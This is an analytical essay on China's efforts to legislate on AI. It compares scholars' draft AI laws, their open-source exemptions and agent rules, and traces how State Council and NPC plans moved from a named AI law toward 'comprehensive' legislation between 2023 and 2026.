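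If large models were not on the list, the company could launch first and register afterwards, with a safety self-assessment. Either way, it would have to test the model before release and audit its service at least every two years. Article 43 adds duties for every developer of a foundation model, whatever its size. The company would have to stop serving customers who seriously break the law, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to oversee the model's development.

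Under the Zhang draft, the company could train and launch the model without permission, unless another law required a licence. Before launch, it would have to assess the risks itself, including bias and effects on the public. If regulators later classified the model as critical because of its size, the company would have to register, appoint a person responsible for security, write an emergency plan and begin the yearly assessments. If the model counted as general AI, the company would also have to do the alignment work and safety reporting required by Article 77. If a critical model harmed someone, the company would have to pay unless it could prove that it was not at fault.

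The biggest practical difference is that only the CASS licence would let the state stop a project before training begins. This matters for dangers that appear during training or that nobody can undo after release. But officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and in 2024 nobody could reliably predict what a new large model would be able to do. The Zhang draft would let regulators examine the actual model, but possibly only after millions of people have started using it.

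If the company gave the model away as open source, for anyone to download and modify, the Zhang draft would not apply, because Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI". The company would no longer have to register the model, assess it every year or align it with human values, however large it was. Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no such exemption. Its Article 71 counts anyone who offers AI to the public as a provider, whether or not they make money from it, so the company would need the same licence or registration as before. It would also struggle to comply, since it could not cut off a customer who runs a downloaded copy. Version 2.0 may have eased this, given the attention it paid to open source.

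The scope of the Zhang exemption is unclear. The draft does not define "open source". Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from joint liability for what others do with them, which would be unnecessary if Article 95 had already excluded all such models from the law. Perhaps the drafters wrote Article 90 for open models that someone charges for. A paid product built on a free open-source model, such as a chatbot service, would probably still fall under the law, whether the model's developer or another firm sold it.

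There are decent reasons to be lenient with open source. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that can free open-source developers from liability. Shen Weixing, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University, explained the reasoning in CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), saying that open models help others innovate and that a developer who gives a model away cannot control what people do with it later. That lack of control is also the best argument against a full exemption, because the developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

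Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supported open source in March 2024, partly because outsiders can check open models more easily. AI Safety in China reported that he also wanted all future models to undergo safety or security certification. These positions are compatible, but certifying all models is hard to reconcile with Article 95. Limiting the exemption to models below the "critical" level would have protected students and small firms without exempting the largest models.

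### Comparing the drafts with the delegates' requests

Both scholars' drafts provided for the security standards and evaluations that Zhou Hongyi had requested for large models. Article 64 of the Zhang draft calls for a national platform with common standards and test data, and the CASS draft would give its National AI Office a similar job. Zhou also wanted developers to build security in from the start. The Zhang draft would require developers of critical AI to plan security measures together with the system, and would encourage all developers to design limits on use into their products.

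The scholars went further than Zhou on human control of very capable AI, where he had only listed loss of control as a risk. But they did not adopt his suggestion that state firms work with companies that combine AI and security. Their closest provision gave safe and reliable AI products priority in government procurement. A company like Zhou's could still have benefited from the Zhang draft, which allows developers to hire outside firms for the yearly assessments.

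Fang Yan and the scholars agreed that China should have a single AI law, but they wanted it to cover quite different things. Neither of her bill's main subjects, state secrets and espionage, appears in the Zhang draft or in version 1.0 of the Model Law. Article 52 of the Model Law does require a security review for AI work that may affect national security. The Zhang draft forbids providers to unlawfully keep or pass on inputs that could identify users, which might prevent some leaks of secrets, but the rule exists to protect privacy. The scholars may have thought the state secrets law already dealt with the rest.

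The similarities do not show that anyone influenced anyone else. Version 1.0 came out more than six months before the 2024 session. Zhang's group is very unlikely to have written 96 articles in the five days after the session. Version 2.0 could have responded to the delegates, but its negative list already existed in 2023. A simpler explanation is that everyone was working from the same material. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) notes that both groups of scholars drew on existing regulatory trends, and a security executive like Zhou knew those rules too.

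On 10 and 11 March, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and called on governments to register AI training runs above a certain size, according to AI Safety in China. Their proposal is closer to the Zhang draft's registration of large foundation models than anything Zhou is known to have proposed.

### The Zhejiang University draft of 2026

Scholars were still drafting AI laws two years later. Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released version 1.0 of their own draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, reported that the team had cut it from 174 articles to 99 over nearly six months, visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries.

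Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the institutes, told the newspaper that AI's risks come from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it, rather than from how powerful the machine is. The draft therefore grades each of these separately. A system's ability to act has four levels, from assisting a person to carrying out work autonomously. Its "cognitive maturity" also has four, based on criteria such as accuracy, explainability and whether it detects unusual inputs. Tasks have three levels of impact. The draft presumes a high impact if a task affects life and health, personal freedom, employment or public safety, among other things. It also bans some uses outright.

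Sun's example was medical imaging. AI can analyse many scans quickly, but a hospital that left difficult cases entirely to it would be trusting it too much. He would rather move a weak system to easier tasks than scrap it.

For the company with the very large model, this would mean assessing a particular version for a particular use and setting. The company's duties might be light when the model drafts emails and heavy when it helps with a diagnosis. This seems to deal with errors better than a size threshold would. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack chooses the task and will not ask for an assessment first. The whole scheme depends on testing cognitive maturity and deciding how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to do both.

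Scholars told the magazine Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms (Yi and Shan, 2026, *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*). The CASS licence could easily have added to the procedures before launch.

Version 2.0 followed on 7 November 2026 and added rules for AI agents. 杨 (2026) explains them in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* with examples from Li Wenlong, who drafted the text. A user who asks an agent to compare the prices of two restaurants has not authorised it to order a meal. Money transfers and other actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm need a person's confirmation or limits the user set in advance. The user can stop a task halfway, but this does not automatically cancel an already binding order.

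The draft also covers agents that work across several companies' apps. A platform that already lets some agents use its ordering system could not refuse another just because it belongs to a competitor, but a user's permission alone would not require a platform to give an agent access. When something goes wrong, each company would be responsible for the part it controls. If an agent pays a bill twice, investigators would have to find out whether the agent sent the instruction twice or the payment service carried it out twice. Meanwhile, the company that serves the user directly would have to accept the complaint, even if it believed a supplier was to blame.

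## Was an AI law already planned, and what became of it?

The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan, which Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023) dates to 6 June 2023, nine months before the March 2024 session. Delegates who called for an AI law in 2024 were asking for something the State Council was already preparing, though the legislature had committed to much less. Since then, the named AI law has been replaced by a promise of "comprehensive" legislation, which still has no public deadline.

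### The promise of June 2023

The State Council divides the draft laws in its annual legislative plan into those it "intends to submit" (拟提请) to the NPC Standing Committee and those it is "preparing to submit" (预备提请). The annex to the 2023 plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, numbers the 17 bills the State Council intended to submit and names the ministry or agency responsible for each. It lists the 34 bills the State Council was only preparing to submit in a single paragraph, without numbers, drafters or dates. The AI law is 25th in that paragraph, between a broadcasting law and a law on pharmacists.

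Several reports missed this. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) announced that a draft "will be submitted" for review in 2023. Feng's South China Morning Post article, *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, placed the AI law among "more than 50 measures up for review". The two groups add up to 51, so the mistake may have come from counting them together. TechNode's *China includes AI law in this year's legislative work plan* (2023) was more careful, noting that there was no specific timeline. The law firm Akin Gump made the same mistake about the following year's plan, writing that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024.

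Bills listed as in preparation are sometimes submitted soon afterwards. The State Council submitted amendments to the accounting and statistics laws within months, and both were listed in the same paragraph as the AI law. But the telecommunications law was still in preparation two years later. Bills with a firmer commitment can also be delayed. The social assistance law was one of the 17 bills for 2023, and the State Council again planned to submit it in 2025.

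### The legislature's five-year plan

On 7 September 2023, the Standing Committee released its own legislative plan for the term ending in 2028. NPC Observer's *China 14th NPC Five-Year Legislative Plan* (2023) translates it in full. The plan lists 130 projects: 79 in Category I, for bills that are fairly ready, and 51 in Category II, for bills that need more work. Category III covers broad subjects that need further research, such as climate change and data ownership. None of the three categories includes an AI law.

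The plan does mention AI in a general clause after Category I. The clause lets the Standing Committee schedule new or amended laws "at the appropriate time" if the Party leadership's decisions require them in certain areas, including national defence, national security and the "healthy development" of AI. An NPC committee later described AI as a research project in this plan, but the text doesn't support that.

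The clause committed the legislature to very little, since it named no law and assigned no one to draft one. It also left the Standing Committee free to take up an AI law as soon as the Party leadership wanted one. The five-year plan is only a guideline in any case, and the committee can add projects through its annual plans.

### Three documents in the spring of 2024

Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee, delivered the committee's annual work report to the NPC on 8 March 2024. The report listed 38 laws that the committee planned to make or revise that year, and none was an AI law. Changhao (2024), in *Previewing the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 Legislative and Oversight Agenda*, expected the formal plan to contain more projects than the report, so the omission did not rule out an AI law.

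The formal plan, released on 8 May, scheduled 39 bills for review, again without an AI law. It also listed "backup projects", which the Standing Committee would probably not review that year. In its post on the plan, NPC Observer (2024) separated AI from the 23 named backup projects and called it a subject for research. In February 2025, however, its newsletter relayed a committee report that called AI legislation a backup project.

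The descriptions of AI as a backup project and as a research topic are both partly right. The Standing Committee's own text lists AI under the heading "backup projects" (预备审议项目), but in a closing passage about subjects to study, next to taxation and internet governance. The passage mentions the "healthy development" of AI and names no law. In it, the Committee also tells "the relevant parties" to get on with research and drafting, and says that review will depend on circumstances. Neither label gave much reason to expect a bill in 2024.

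The State Council published its plan a day later. Its official notice, *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), reported that the cabinet would submit 21 draft laws and did not mention AI. The AI law was again among the bills in preparation, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The cabinet was thus still preparing a specific AI law, while the legislature had listed AI only as a subject for legislation.

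### A "framework draft"

The best public evidence that the AI law was being drafted is the reply to a bill that Fang Yan and other deputies filed in March 2024. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had drawn up a "framework draft". The NPC's education and science committee was doing its own research and promised to urge the drafters to speed up.

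The framework draft was progress from a year earlier, when the same committee had reported only preliminary research by government agencies. But the draft was probably closer to an outline than to a finished text, and the ministry did not publish it.

Other replies from the same year show that the AI law was well ahead of a proposed law on computer chips and some way behind one on climate change. Deputies who wanted the chips law were told that its necessity and feasibility needed more study. The environment ministry had already completed a draft of the climate law, though neither that law nor the AI law had reached the Standing Committee. For a digital economy law, an NPC committee had formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies.

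### Wang Hongyu's case for going slowly

Wang Hongyu gave the fullest official explanation of this caution on 11 July 2024, at an internet law conference in Beijing. He directed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's legal staff. Geopolitechs, whose author recorded the speech, notes that an official in his position needs approval to speak at such an event, and treats his remarks as the institution's view.

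Wang accepted that AI raised problems of intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics. But he thought that people should not exaggerate the risks of a technology at an early stage, because too much concern for safety could hold back development and cause China to lose its competitive position. In his view, "not developing" was itself the greatest threat to *anquan*. He mentioned Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each self-propelled road vehicle and is a standard example of a law that held back an industry by regulating it too early.

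He wanted to start with China's existing laws, which courts and legislators could interpret to cover new questions, such as whether a developer may train a large model on copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses under special authorisation, as they had for connected cars. Where these methods were not enough, the legislature could amend an existing law or pass a "small, fast, and nimble" (小快灵) one. He also thought the criminal law might need changes to deal with serious abuse of AI.

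Wang did not rule out a general AI law, but he wanted it to cover basic questions common to the whole field, fit with existing data and cybersecurity laws, and leave the details of each use to other rules. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years, and China has not enacted one so far.

### One comprehensive law or several narrow ones?

Wang's approach works well when an AI product has one main use. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which reached the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, is a good example. According to the People's Daily report on the session, a self-driving car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before anyone could register it and put it on the road. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the car's traffic violations, would have to keep it safe on the road and secure against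 attack, and could not exaggerate what it can do. These duties are clear, and regulators can check most of them. They also partly answer Min Weidong's 2024 question about who is responsible for a self-driving car.

Narrow laws can also be slow. The traffic revision appeared in the same 2023 paragraph as the AI law, and the government took more than three years to submit it to the legislature.

Supporters of a comprehensive law argue that AI is spreading through too many parts of life at once. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told the Global Times in 2023 that AI in medicine, transport, finance and education had already infringed people's rights and created hidden dangers to public safety. He pointed out that the government's 2017 AI development plan had called for an initial system of AI laws. But the system in that plan was one of laws, ethics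 and policies, which need not include a comprehensive law.

A better argument is that ministries and cities have limited power to make rules. Only the NPC and its Standing Committee can create crimes or set the basic rules of civil law, as Changhao notes, so a ministry can't make it a crime to release a dangerous model. Shenzhen had a local AI regulation by 2023, and in October 2026 the magazine Outlook (瞭望) described local AI laws as scouting the way for more forward-looking safety rules. Local trials help show what works, but people all over the country can use a model that a company releases in one city. This is a good reason for national legislation, though the legislature could pass several small laws instead of one big one.

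The argument from timing is stronger. Interpreting existing law usually means waiting for a dispute, and a narrow law can only cover a use that somebody has already identified. Both approaches are reasonable for copyright or faulty cars, where people can learn from early mistakes and compensate for the damage. They are much less suitable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its developer could not control, because the first serious failure might be impossible to repair. Wang's comparison with early cars depends on society being able to wait safely for problems to appear. Somebody would have to check the most capable models for these dangers before release, and none of the methods on his list would clearly require that.

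A comprehensive law would not necessarily do so either. It could consist mostly of support for industry and broad principles, and could take years to agree on. Geopolitechs expected safety standards to matter more to companies than "principles and vague laws", which is probably right for most products. The most useful combination would be a short national law giving a regulator the power to test the most capable models, technical standards for the tests, and separate laws for uses such as driving. Wang's idea of a general law limited to basic questions is compatible with this, although he did not propose such testing.

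### The title disappears in 2025

The State Council's next plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), no longer named the AI law. The law was not among the 16 bills the State Council intended to submit or the 25 others it was preparing. Instead, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, the State Council promised briefly to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作).

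This brought the State Council's wording into line with the legislature's. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) again put the "healthy development" of AI at the end of its backup projects. The State Council's new phrase could cover one AI law, several, or amendments to old ones. The change shows that the government no longer wanted to promise a law with the old title. The State Council gave no reason for it, so it is unclear from the plan whether the science ministry had stopped work on its draft.

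The legislature did act on AI in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee's plan had listed the amendment for a first review. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, an overview from a legal directory, notes that the amendment introduced provisions on the safe development of AI in national statute for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision.

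The article is mostly a statement of policy. It lists what the state should promote but sets no testing or reporting requirements for developers. Its practical value is that regulators can now cite a national statute when writing more detailed rules on AI safety.

Chambers saw a shift in 2025 from a separate AI law towards working within existing law, but added that China was still exploring "unified legislative solutions".

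### "Comprehensive" legislation in 2026

Officials talked about AI legislation much more in 2026, at first with some caution. In March, Zhao Leji told the NPC that the legislature would step up research on AI-related laws, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research*. On 12 March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up that research. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that she also promised regulations within the year, but for airspace management rather than AI.

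The wording became stronger on 11 May, when the State Council and the Standing Committee both released their annual plans. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the translation by the National Law Review (2026). It also promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The significant change from 2025 was the word "comprehensive", but comprehensive legislation could still mean a set of laws, and the State Council did not bring back the old title in this passage.

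An AI law does not seem to have been among the legislature's main priorities. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) highlighted nine laws from the Standing Committee's plan, including ones on road traffic, teachers and childcare, but none on AI. The plan may still have included an AI law as a backup project, which a news summary could easily leave out.

Later that month, the justice ministry said it had comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda, as MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reports. The Supreme People's Court said it planned new judicial rules on AI and data property rights over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026). The court's opinion on AI disputes followed in September. Wang had recommended much the same order, with courts applying existing law while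 the legislature took its time.

The National Development and Reform Commission then made two public promises. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, held a press conference, which the technology site ITHome (IT之家) reported under a headline about speeding up the "AI Law" (《人工智能法》). The remarks quoted in the article are about other things, so the headline is weak evidence that the old title had officially returned. Jiang called for systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies, and said that people must remain in charge of AI's development. He also wanted the government to deal with AI's effects on jobs and incomes.

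A clearer promise came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法), drawing on its experience of governing AI so far. Caixin reports that she called this the main framework of a wider legal system. China would also speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. The government apparently now plans to have both a comprehensive law and several narrow ones. Wang Ruomeng gave no date for a draft, and Caixin noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

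Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session at which it passed several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and the Antarctic. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them. The committee did ratify the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an international body China proposed in 2025.

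No draft AI law had publicly reached the Standing Committee by then. Bills that need three readings usually take at least six months after the first, so an AI law would probably need its first reading by about September 2027 to pass before the current NPC's term ends in March 2028.
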